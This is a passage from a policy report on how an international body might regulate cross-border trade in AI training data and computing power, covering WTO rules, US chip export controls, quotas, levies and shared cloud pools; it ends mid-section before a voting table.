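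China has some of the strictest rules. A company that wants to send personal data abroad may have to pass a government security assessment, file a standard contract or obtain a certificate, depending largely on how many people the data covers. The assessment is compulsory for data on more than one million people. Since 2024, companies have been able to send non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people without any of these steps, unless they run critical infrastructure. No exemption applies to "important data", a term Cory complains is defined so vaguely that officials can apply it after the fact. The United States also restricts sending bulk sensitive personal data to China and other "countries of concern".

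Some trade agreements, such as the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, commit their members to let data flow freely, with exceptions for privacy, national security and other public goals. The United States had promoted such commitments since 1997, but in November 2023 it stopped supporting some of them at the WTO because it wanted more freedom to regulate its technology companies. *Model Digital Economy Agreement with Commentary* (2026), from the intergovernmental Digital Cooperation Organization, provides clauses on data flows, privacy and AI that governments can adopt.

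Certification applies to companies rather than countries. Under the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, which began among Pacific Rim economies, a company shows that its handling of personal data meets a common standard. Certification makes it easier for others to trust the company with data, but does not give anyone a right to receive it.

The WTO has made little progress on data. At its ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, members let a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions expire. The ban dated from 1998. Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* notes that it had lapsed once before, from 1999 to 2001. The United States wanted to make the ban permanent, while Brazil and India preferred a shorter extension, according to GTR's *Breakaway group of WTO members adopts first global digital trade rules*. In principle, a government that has not promised otherwise could now charge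 duty on a dataset from abroad, but its customs officers would need a way to detect the transfer.

In response, 66 members decided to go ahead with an Agreement on Electronic Commerce among themselves, according to *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Junio, 2026). The group now has 67 members, including China, the European Union and Britain but not the United States or India. The agreement takes effect after 45 acceptances. The EU's acceptance counts once for each of its 27 member states, so 18 others would be enough. Switzerland is still deciding and is holding a public consultation until 28 January 2027, according to *WTO* (Ziegler, 2026).

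The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) mostly covers matters such as electronic signatures and paperless customs. Members may not charge customs duties on transmissions between them, and each must have a law protecting personal data. If they choose to publish government data, they should try to make it easy for software to read. They don't have to let data cross borders, and they may restrict transfers to protect privacy if their law offers some general way to make transfers. CCIA, a technology industry association, objected in *Implications of the Privacy Exception in the WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2024) that this exception lets countries block data flows.

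Even this modest agreement is not formally part of the WTO's rules, because adding it requires a consensus of all members. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes a long argument in July over whether the participating countries may use the WTO's staff and director-general. Pakistan said it did not object to the agreement's substance. A treaty that made countries share data or pay for it would be far more controversial, so its supporters would probably have to set up a separate body.

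### What the proposed body could do

The body could start with a register of datasets. Holders would enter each dataset's size, origin, legal basis and terms of use but keep the data itself private. The entry could include a digital fingerprint, a short code that software computes from the file, which would help an honest laboratory later prove to an inspector which file it had used. The fingerprint would rarely catch cheating, because changing a single record in the file changes the code. Registration might be compulsory for large transfers of personal data, such as records of more than a million people, and voluntary for the rest.

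With standard licences, hospitals and universities would not have to negotiate each sale from scratch. A licence could state what the buyer may train on the data, whether it may pass the data on, and what it owes in return. This would help small organisations most, because they can rarely afford lawyers who know several countries' data laws.

The rules for genetic resources offer a precedent for paying the countries that data comes from. Under the Nagoya Protocol of 2010, a company that wants to study a plant from a member country may need that country's permission and must agree on how to share the benefits. But researchers can often use genetic sequences from open databases without needing the plant itself, and the protocol's permission system doesn't clearly cover these sequences. In 2024 governments created the Cali Fund, which asks large companies that use such sequences to voluntarily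 pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, regardless of which country the sequences came from.

Contributions are hard to trace with scraped text, too. A levy on AI companies would avoid this problem, but it might not raise much. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would pay $50 million a year at a rate of 0.1%. If a hundred countries shared this equally, each would get $500,000, enough for about 16 advanced chips at $30,000 each. Members of the e-commerce agreement could still collect such a levy, because the ban on customs duties does not cover internal taxes and fees.

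Another precedent involves payment in kind. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu virus, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Four years later, members of the World Health Organization agreed on a system for sharing samples. Vaccine makers that benefit from the samples help fund the system and promise to provide products or other help in a pandemic. A dataset licence could similarly require the buyer to hand over a working copy of the model it trains on the data, which may be worth more to a health service than a small fee.

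Guaranteed access could take the form of a shared library of weather archives, satellite images, research data and text in many languages. Copying the data would cost little, but someone would have to pay to clean, store and update it. Countries that are behind in AI development would also need computers to use the library. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing facilities for them, with contracts that prevent the operators from extracting users' data or making it hard for users to switch providers.

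None of these measures would slow a leading country much. Its companies already have most of the public web, and withholding a few national datasets would barely affect a general model. A cap on data would be even harder to enforce, because developers can also generate text with their own models or use distillation to learn from a rival's. Cory describes how Chinese laboratories used fraudulent accounts and proxy services to distil American models. To a regulator monitoring the network, this traffic might look like ordinary customer queries.

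### A chest X-ray dataset from Peru

Suppose that public hospitals in Peru hold two million chest X-rays and test results showing which patients had tuberculosis. An American lab has ten million scans from the United States and Europe, but its diagnostic model misses too many cases in Lima. The Peruvian scans could fix that. Cory says that foreign data appeals to China partly because health and genetic data from different populations is valuable, and American companies have much the same interest.

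The hospitals first have to turn their records into a dataset. Staff match each scan to the right result, correct errors and remove names. This may take a year, and the hospitals have little money for it, so the laboratory pays them an advance under the licence. Removing names isn't enough to make the data anonymous, because an unusual implant together with a date of treatment could identify someone. An ethics committee checks what patients agreed to and excludes some records.

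The hospitals then enter the dataset in the register and choose a standard licence. Under this licence, the laboratory may use the scans for lung disease for five years, but may not sell them, try to identify patients or train other products on them. Current trade law would be of little use here, because the e-commerce agreement does not bind the United States, which has not joined, and most of its rules don't apply to information that a government holds.

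The price of a dataset depends on who else can buy it. One company might pay $6 million for exclusive use, while five companies might pay $2 million each for a dataset their rivals also have. Peru would earn more by selling to all five, and patients elsewhere might get better products. But if Bolivia and Ecuador offer similar scans, buyers can make the sellers compete until the price falls close to the cost of preparing the data. The body could set a minimum price to prevent this. A Bolivian university that wanted the Peruvian scans would also have to pay that price, unless the rules exempted buyers in following countries.

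Next, the laboratory needs access to the scans. If it receives a copy, Peru has to trust it with them forever. The hospitals could instead keep the scans on a server they control and let the laboratory send its model there for training, so that only the updated weights leave the country. This is safer, but models sometimes memorise examples, so someone would have to test the weights before they left. The server would also need suitable chips. If Peru had to rent them from an American cloud company, American courts might still be able to order the company to hand over the data.

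After a year the laboratory starts selling the improved model. It gives Peru's public hospitals a free copy and pays Peru 3% of sales, or $1.2 million on sales of $40 million. Doctors in Lima find more cases of tuberculosis. The laboratory's staff have learned how to build a better diagnostic system, while Peruvian engineers have mostly learned how to prepare data. Peru is better off, but the gap in ability to build AI may have grown. A licence that placed Peruvian engineers in the training team, or let them adapt the model's weights for other diseases, would do more to narrow that gap than a higher royalty.

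If the hospitals later suspect that the laboratory has used the scans for another product, they will struggle to prove it. The register's inspectors could examine the laboratory's training records, if the treaty gave them that right. Deleting the scans wouldn't remove what a model had learned from them. The body could order the laboratory to pay damages or withdraw the product, and could bar the laboratory from every dataset in the register. The ban would be a serious threat only if the register contained data the laboratory couldn't get elsewhere.

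### Two plans for a World Data Organization

The World Data Organization, whose name suggests it could do all this, already exists. Its members adopted a charter and elected a council at its founding meeting in Beijing on 30 March 2026, according to Xinhua's *World Data Organization established in Beijing* (2026). Its chair is Tan Tieniu, the Communist Party secretary of Nanjing University, and its secretary-general is Yang Jie, a former chairman of the phone company China Mobile.

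SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports in *World Data Organization Launches in Beijing as “WTO for Data”* that the World Data Organization had more than 200 members from over 40 countries, nearly 70% of them companies. Seven months later, a Xinhua report by 胡 and 赵 (2026), *世界数据组织航运贸易数字化专业委员会成立*, put membership at just over a hundred, without explaining the difference. The charter's aims include researching data policy, collecting the world's data rules in one place, helping members comply with them, and offering training and certification. The organisation also wants to narrow the "data divide" between countries.

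*China inaugurates World Data Organization in Beijing* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the organisation told China Daily it will not set binding rules, so the label "WTO for data" is misleading. The organisation is a non-governmental association under Chinese law whose members have equal votes, and it cannot make a company share a dataset or a government pay for one. It hopes to be an influential centre for data governance by about 2030.

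The World Data Organization could still influence how others regulate trade in data. The law firm Alston & Bird thinks it might offer an alternative to the Cross-Border Privacy Rules and to the EU's system of approving countries with adequate privacy protection. Cory sees it as part of a long-term Chinese strategy to shape global rules, but adds that it may come to nothing, like an earlier Chinese initiative on data flows. Its work so far has been practical. By November it had five branches, for health care, shipping, energy, open-source data and cooperation with Southeast Asia, according to another Xinhua report, *世界数据组织与DONA基金会签署合作谅解备忘录* (高, 2026). If the health care branch wrote a good standard licence, hospitals might adopt it voluntarily.

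The political scientist Ian Bremmer had proposed a very different World Data Organization in November 2019. Like-minded countries that believed in online openness would set and enforce rules on privacy and digital trade, according to GZERO Media (2019), which belongs to Bremmer's company Eurasia Group. GZERO Media saw two difficulties. Western governments disagreed about how far to protect privacy at the expense of technology companies' profits, and it was unclear whether to include China. Joining the WTO had not made China politically liberal, but excluding it from a new body could deepen the split that Bremmer wanted to avoid.

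| | Bremmer's plan (2019) | World Data Organization (2026) | Proposed body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Like-minded states | Companies, institutions and individuals | States, including leading and following countries |
| Binding rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Main purpose | Common rules for privacy and digital trade | Cooperation, standards and training | Balancing the speed of AI development |
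| China's role | Unresolved | Founder and host | Member, if it agrees to join |

Bremmer's plan has legal force, unlike the Beijing organisation, but it doesn't share that organisation's aim of helping countries that are short of data. Neither would limit how far ahead a leading country could get.

### Privacy, surveillance and the case for free flow

A body that encouraged trade in personal data would put more people's privacy at risk. According to the WTO, only 42% of low-income economies have data protection laws, compared with 92% of high-income ones. A payment for each record would also reward governments for collecting more data about their citizens. The body could refuse to register personal data from countries without adequate laws, but that would exclude many of the countries it was meant to help. It would be better to help these countries pass and enforce such laws first, and to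 trade data about crops, soil and weather in the meantime.

Surveillance is harder to prevent by contract, because a licence can't override the law of the buyer's country. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist intelligence work, and Cory stresses that no independent court could stop the state from taking a company's data. He also cites a more cautious reading of the law, and concedes that public evidence is not enough to establish whether China deliberately collects foreign data through its companies. American authorities can also demand data from companies, but courts have more power to restrain them. Keeping sensitive records in their home country and training foreign models on them there would reduce the danger from both governments. The register would also need protection, since spies could use it to choose which hospitals or ministries to break into.

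Supporters of free flow argue that managed trade would hurt the countries it was meant to help. Large companies can afford to comply with dozens of data laws, while a start-up in Nairobi may give up. The WTO cites a study finding that apps with AI reach substantially more foreign users than apps without it, but that strict limits on data flows halve this advantage. Kate Kallot, founder of the data company Amini, warns in the same report that strict localisation could cut Africa off from AI, because the continent has less than 2% of the world's data centre capacity. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* also warns that restricting public climate data would most harm poor countries, which can't afford to buy it.

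Economic simulations support a middle position. The WTO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimated that world output would fall by 4.5% if every country completely blocked data flows. They estimated that it would also fall by nearly 1% if every country abolished its rules on data flows, because people would be less willing to share data they couldn't protect. Neither scenario closely matches the proposal, in which the international body would open some flows and charge for others.

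Free flow of data can also make every country richer while widening the gap in AI between them. Aaronson points out that companies with more computing power are better placed to extract and use data. If Peru and the United States can use each other's datasets, American companies can do more with them. In the WTO's main simulation of AI's effects up to 2040, incomes rise by 14% in high-income economies and 8% in low-income ones. The gain in low-income economies rises to 11% with better digital infrastructure there, and to 15% with wider use of AI as well, neither of which is a restriction on data.

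The case for managed trade is strongest for datasets like the Peruvian X-rays, which are sensitive, expensive to prepare and hard to replace. Weather records and other public data are better left free. If the body charged for those too, universities and small companies in following countries would probably be the first to stop using them.

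## Regulating trade in computing power

Any number of countries can use the same dataset, but chips sent to one country are unavailable to others, and while one hospital is training a model on them, another has to wait. Chips also have serial numbers, sit in buildings and use electricity, so a regulator can estimate how much computing power a country has, which is nearly impossible to do for data.

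Sastry and colleagues argue that large AI projects are easy to detect because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, for example, draws about 140 megawatts, including cooling, which is hard to hide from the local grid operator. Computing power is also easy to measure and report, and only a few companies make the chips.

### From design to data centre

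A company such as Nvidia or AMD designs an AI chip. TSMC prints the design onto silicon in Taiwan, using machines from ASML, which delivers only a few dozen of its most advanced ones a year. The chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor working. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory. A packaging plant joins the memory and processor, other firms build the packaged chips into servers, and most of the servers go to a few large cloud companies.

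The chip supply chain is much more spread out at its beginning. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) traces its metals to mines in countries including Kazakhstan, Japan and the Philippines. A regulator could ignore most of the chain and count finished chips as they leave the packaging plants, which would require the cooperation of a few companies, mostly in East Asia. The main exception is China, where Huawei designs its own chips and local factories make them.

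Concentration also makes supply slow to grow. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites S&P Global's analysis that factories, packaging plants and memory makers have struggled to keep up with demand.

### Counting chips, cloud time and model weights

Chips differ in computing power, so a regulator would need a common unit. American export rules use "total processing performance" (TPP), roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip does per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The H100 has the same TPP but less memory.

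*OHGOOD*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, describes an international non-profit that would keep a register of AI chips and their owners. The non-profit would receive each new chip's unique identifier and details. The register would cover only chips that could play a significant part in training a high-risk model, so it would exclude games consoles. Owners would presumably also have to report sales and breakages. Inspectors could check these reports without looking for every chip. If 1% of the chips in a 10,000-chip data centre were missing, an inspector who looked for 300 chips chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

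Regulators can measure cloud computing in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). Cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill their customers. Irwin and colleagues note that the largest cloud companies also collect data on whether a customer is training a model or running one. They propose that cloud companies check AI developers' tax reports on behalf of governments.

When computing power is rented across borders, it is hard to decide which country's total it should count towards. Suppose a Malaysian data centre has 10,000 chips and rents 7,000 of them to a Chinese company. A count by location gives Malaysia 10,000 chips and China none. A count by user gives Malaysia 3,000 and China 7,000. A cap would have to count by user, because otherwise a country at its limit could rent more chips abroad. Cloud companies would then need to know who their customers are and who owns them, and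 a customer can hide this by renting through a subsidiary or a reseller.

Model weights are the hardest to count. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, so a country can get the benefit of a large training run without importing any chips. A regulator could require developers to report every training run above a certain size and to get a licence before sending the weights abroad. It could not count the copies made after that, and a licence would be pointless for open-weight models. But anyone running a model needs chips, which the register would cover.

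### A quota system run from Washington

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy AI chips almost freely.
- China, Russia and the other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none.
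- Each remaining country had an allowance of 790 million TPP up to the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

A country in the middle tier could double its allowance by signing an agreement with Washington. A buyer could also import about 1,700 chips a year outside the allowance, and approved companies could build larger data centres. The rule also required licences to send the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to many countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

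The US AI Diffusion Rule came closer than any other government measure to setting national compute quotas for the whole world. It had a unit of measurement, a number for each country and a way to handle small orders, all of which the proposed body could copy. But its purpose was nearly the opposite of the body's, because it was meant to protect the American lead. India and Luxembourg had no vote on the rule, which gave them the same allowance, about one chip for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 13 in Luxembourg.

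The quotas never took effect. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes this to protests from industry and allied governments. BIS promised a replacement but did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026.

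The long interval caused confusion. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies may have used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without a licence. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that such sales had always required a licence, because the requirement for companies headquartered in China predated the tier rule.

### The controls in force in late 2026

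Since then, the United States has made it easier to sell some chips directly to China and harder for Chinese companies to use chips in other countries.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began considering applications for such exports case by case, rather than refusing them by default. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the main conditions: enough supply in the United States, testing by an independent American laboratory, and checks on customers. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Chinese importer must also check its own customers so that no banned organisation can use the chips over the internet.

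Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports figures released by a House of Representatives committee. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000. If China received all the approved chips and each were as powerful as an H200, its AI computing power would grow by nearly half.

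A stricter rule, on remote access, took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies getting round chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That is only about 760 H200s. As Morrison Foerster explain, data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among several sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

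The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks buyers there might pass them on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A university in São Paulo may need a US licence for chips that an American cloud company can install in the same city without one. The exemption makes the chips easier to track but pushes Brazil towards renting computing power from American companies. An international register could give American officials some of the same assurance without favouring American buyers, if the officials trusted it.

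### China limits its own imports

The Chinese government objected strongly to the November rule. A foreign ministry spokesman called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule went against an understanding between the two presidents, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

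But China also restricts purchases of American chips. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) describes a plan in July under which companies had to tell officials how many chips they wanted and why. Officials might keep the total below 200,000, partly to protect Chinese chip makers. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). So at that stage China's policy probably limited deliveries more than the American licences did.

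Even approved chips were not always usable. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that most of each company's American allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that this meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which didn't have enough electricity to run them.

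China's caution makes sense for a country that expects its supplier to cut it off again. Aaronson describes a similar policy for software, a 2022 directive that requires state-owned companies in finance, energy and other sectors to replace foreign programs by 2027. Offering China more chips through the proposed body might therefore not speed up its AI development much, since the government might turn some of them down. The body would also have to decide whether a country that refuses chips to protect its own industry still counts as being held back.

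### What trade law allows

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's main treaty on goods, bans most limits on the quantity of a product that a country imports or exports. The ban covers export licences as well as quotas. In 2014, the WTO's appeal judges ruled against China's export quotas on rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need. China dropped the quotas the following year.

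In December 2022 China filed a complaint against the American chip controls, arguing that they broke the ban on quantitative limits and discriminated against China. The complaint has not led to a ruling.

The United States relies on the treaty's security exception, which lets a country do what "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations, and trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply armed forces. The United States has long argued that each country judges for itself whether the exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In 2019, a panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia held that it could check whether an emergency existed. In 2022, another panel rejected the American security argument for tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed, but the appeals court has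 had no judges since 2020 because the United States had blocked new appointments, so the ruling is not binding.

The security argument is more convincing for chips than for steel, since an army can also use chips to analyse satellite images or design weapons. The recent licences weaken that argument. According to Reuters, the Pentagon lists all four companies that the House committee named (Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the car maker BYD) as allegedly linked to China's military. The US government cannot easily argue that a sale endangers national security while approving it in return for a quarter of the price. It could answer that it approves only older chips, under conditions that keep the risk low.

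Quotas set by the proposed body would face the same ban on quantitative limits. The security exception would not fit them well, because it protects a country's own security rather than a balance between countries. Under another article, any permitted quotas should roughly preserve the shares of trade that countries would have had without them, but the body would use quotas to change those shares to balance AI development.

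WTO members could solve the problem with a waiver. They granted one in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, whose participants refuse to trade rough diamonds with other countries in order to keep diamonds from financing wars. A waiver formally needs the votes of three quarters of the members, but in practice they seek consensus, which any one member can block. Countries in the computing power scheme could instead promise not to sue each other, but countries outside it could still sue.

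A levy is easier to reconcile with trade law than a quota, because the ban on quantitative limits does not cover duties, taxes and other charges. No ruling has settled whether a charge that a company pays in chips would qualify for this exception. The US constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the body would probably have to collect the levy somewhere else, such as at the packaging plants. Cloud computing comes under a separate treaty on services, which has no equally general ban on limiting exports.

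### National quotas

The body could give each country a yearly allowance of new computing power. To hold a country to a chosen growth rate, it could use this formula:

allowance = (yearly growth − 1) × installed computing power + replacements for retired chips

A country with 12 million H100-equivalents that is allowed to double its computing power in a year could add another 12 million, plus replacements. If its companies had already ordered 11.7 million, the American cloud company could buy only 300,000 of the 500,000 chips it ordered that year. The other 200,000 would have to wait, however much the company was willing to pay.

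Quotas are the most direct way to slow a leading country, but they do not ensure that other countries get more chips. If the United States used up its quota, Nvidia might sell more chips in Europe or the Gulf, or TSMC might make fewer. Quotas on imports alone would also give the United States a strong reason to build its own factories and China a strong reason to speed up Huawei's production. Covering domestic production as well would solve this, but the body would then regulate national industry and not just trade.

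The body could let countries sell allowances they don't use. If an American company would pay $10,000 for the right to install one more chip, Kenya could earn $20 million a year by selling 2,000 allowances. World computing power would stay under the same overall limit. But the United States would be buying faster growth, and Kenya would have money instead of chips, which it might well prefer. Heavy trading would share the benefits of AI more widely but do little to balance how fast countries develop it.

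### A levy in kind

Another option is a levy that takes a percentage of new chips from the leading countries and gives them to the others. Suppose the world makes 100 units of computing power a year, of which the leader gets 60, the second country 25 and all the others together 15. A 10% levy on the first two countries' new supply would move 8.5 units a year to the others. Suppose also that countries already own 200 units in total, divided in the same shares, and that no chips wear out.

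| | Leader | Second country | All others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New supply without the levy | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| New supply with the levy | 54 | 22.5 | 23.5 |
| Already installed | 120 | 50 | 30 |
| Total after one year | 174 | 72.5 | 53.5 |
| Share of the total | 58% | 24% | 18% |

The others receive 57% more chips than they otherwise would, while the leader's share of all computing power falls only from 60% to 58%. After five years at the same rate of supply, its share would be just under 56%, and it could never go below 54%. The share falls faster if supply keeps growing. If supply grew at the recent rate of about two and a half times a year, the installed stock would equal about two thirds of a year's supply instead of two years' supply, and the leader's share would fall to 56% after the first year.

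When supply grows that fast, a country that gets 10% fewer chips is only about six weeks behind where it would have been, while a group that gets 57% more is almost six months ahead. The leader's delay does not grow over the years, because its purchases are always lower by the same 10%. A levy of this size would therefore help the group considerably but barely limit the leader. It would also leave the ratio between the leader and the second country unchanged at 2.4 to 1, so it would do nothing about the rivalry between the United States and China.

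The cost could still be large. If makers sold ten million chips a year in these shares, at $30,000 each, the levy would take 850,000 of them, worth about $25 billion. The 25% payment on H200 sales to China suggests that chip makers will accept a charge to reach a market, but that payment gives Nvidia access to customers it would otherwise lose, and a levy for the benefit of other countries would offer it much less. Irwin and colleagues rate a tax on computing operations as riskier for innovation than a tax on the text that models produce for final users. A levy on chips would have a similar drawback, since it would raise the cost of research and training as well as finished services.

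The body could collect money and buy chips with it, which would let each country choose what it needed, such as fewer chips and a new power line. When chips are scarce, however, a small buyer with money may still have to wait behind companies that order hundreds of thousands at a time. Payment in kind would let it get chips sooner.

### A shared pool of cloud time

The body could own or rent chips in several large data centres and give each following country a number of chip-hours. The country's universities, hospitals and companies would use these over the internet, so the chips would not need to move there.

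A pool of 50,000 chips in use 80% of the time would supply about 350 million chip-hours a year. If a hundred countries shared these equally, each would get 3.5 million. Training the model with 100 billion weights takes about 4.2 million chip-hours, so a country could train one such model about every 14 months. More sensibly, it could adapt hundreds of existing models to its own languages and medical records. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the whole pool would cost $700 million a year.

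Several governments already run similar schemes at home. Aaronson describes European supercomputers that are open to start-ups, an American programme that gives researchers computing time, and vouchers that 17 Chinese cities offer for renting chips in state-run data centres. Most of these schemes exist to help domestic users; the European "AI factories", for example, accept only European users. Bernabei and colleagues report that a UN advisory body wanted "federated access" to compute across borders. A policy brief for T20 Brasil, a network of research institutes that advised the G20 group of large economies, recommended that G20 countries agree to invest in open computing resources.

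A shared pool of computing power avoids several problems that come with giving countries chips. It can serve a country without reliable electricity, and the universities that use it never hold chips that could be smuggled out. Researchers in Kenya can use the same machines while researchers in Peru are asleep. But countries that use the pool would still depend on the country that hosts the data centre, which could cut off their access. Spreading the chips over several hosts, some of them outside the two leading countries, would help, as would letting the body transfer a country's computing hours from one host to another.

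### Smuggling and idle chips

A levy in kind could make smuggling worse. If Chinese buyers would pay $45,000 on the black market for a chip that normally costs $30,000, a dealer who buys it at the normal price makes $15,000. A university that received it free would make the whole $45,000. Hundreds of small recipients in dozens of countries would also be harder to watch than a few cloud companies. The body could lend the chips instead of giving them away, check a sample every few months, and stop deliveries to any recipient that couldn't account for its chips.

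Sastry and colleagues mention a technical measure that might help, which is to physically limit how fast chips can exchange data. When thousands of chips train one model, they must constantly share results, so slow connections make a huge cluster inefficient. A hospital with 16 chips would hardly notice the limit, but the chips would be much less useful to a smuggler supplying a frontier laboratory. However, following countries might reasonably resent getting chips that could never train a large model, and developers keep finding ways to train with less communication.

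Hong Kong is rich and still couldn't power the chips it received, and idle chips are probably a bigger problem in the poorest countries. Ten thousand H100s and their cooling use about 14 megawatts continuously, about as much as 11,000 American homes. If a country waits two years for a substation, world sales of computing power will grow about sixfold in that time, and its chips will be a much smaller share of the total than the treaty intended. The body should deliver chips only where a site, electricity and technicians are ready, and offer cloud time everywhere else.

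Misuse for surveillance is hard to detect after the chips are delivered, because a register would show only where they are. Bernabei and colleagues suggest that software on the chip could report a few facts, such as whether a training run exceeded a set size, without revealing the training data. This might reveal that a ministry was training a large model, but surveillance usually involves running a small model, which a check on training size would not detect.

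### Whether the case is stronger for chips or for cloud providers

In *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis and colleagues (2024) ask which parts of AI policy warrant international cooperation. They compare nine areas by four conditions that give governments a reason to cooperate: effects that cross borders, companies that can escape a rule by moving, governments with unequal ability to regulate, and national systems that need to work together. They find a strong case for international oversight of compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power, and a weaker or mixed case for an international approach to chip distribution.

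Countries plausibly have more reason to cooperate on checking who rents chips than on deciding how chips are distributed. If Malaysia checks who rents its chips and a neighbouring country doesn't, customers with something to hide will rent from the neighbour, so how well each country's rule works depends on the others' rules. But the few countries that control the supply of chips can already decide who gets them, and they would lose that power if they shared the decision.

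This is a weaker objection to the proposed body than it may seem, because the four conditions mainly concern governments' reasons to cooperate and don't include fairness to countries without chips. A rule can be worth having even if the most powerful countries have little to gain from it, but getting them to agree to it will be much harder. The body would therefore do better to start with cloud providers. The United States already wants to know who rents advanced chips abroad, and following countries would benefit if shared checks replaced some of the American licences. The body would also need the providers' records later, either to run a pool of cloud time or to check whether a country had exceeded its quota.

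## How the body could be built: powers, votes and precedents

An agreement to share cloud companies' customer records could be short and would need few institutions to run it. An agreement to limit how many chips the United States buys would need inspectors, judges and penalties that a great power couldn't ignore. Countries have tried to use treaties to balance each other before, in nuclear technology, seabed mining, coffee and battleships, with mixed results.

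### The treaty and its members

Governments could create one organisation or several. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies, none of which has authority over the others. Separate bodies would suit following countries because a shared pool of cloud time could open years before governments agreed on a cap. But leading countries could join the body that checks cloud customers and stay out of the one that sets quotas. The Carnegie Endowment also warns that governments unhappy with one body can turn to a rival.

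The treaty needs a rule for when it takes effect. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only after 55 countries had joined, including enough industrialised ones to account for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A similar rule for AI could use shares of computing power, but the United States has 72% of the compute added since 2022. If the rule required members with more than 28% of that compute, the treaty could not take effect without the United States, the country it is mainly meant to slow down. A lower threshold would allow it to take effect without American membership.

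The body also needs a rule for ending. For a cap on training compute adopted for safety, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) would give members five years to agree on conditions for relaxing it, after which they could extend it by two years or let it end. A cap meant for balance could have a simpler test, such as ending when the leader's compute fell below twice the runner-up's. Finke would also let a member leave early in extraordinary circumstances, on four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest builders have taken to put up a frontier data centre. Such short notice protects a leading country that fears an outsider is catching up, but it would give a Kenyan hospital network that relies on the shared pool very little time to find another supplier.

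A small club of countries could start soonest. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggest that a few states might begin and others join later. Ho and colleagues point out that clubs make decisions more easily but may find it harder to recruit other countries. Countries outside the founding group would then face chip rules they had no part in writing.

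The body would need the cooperation of Taiwan's chip factories, but China would not accept Taiwan as a member state. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes a full draft treaty, suggests copying a nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

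Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* would give companies, researchers and civil society groups equal representation with governments. Companies hold most of the records the proposed body would need. But if the body set quotas, Nvidia would be voting on how much it could sell, so it would be safer to let companies advise but not vote.

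### Votes and rules

Voting rules largely determine whether a cap could ever restrict anyone. The table applies five rules to a proposal to cut the American quota.

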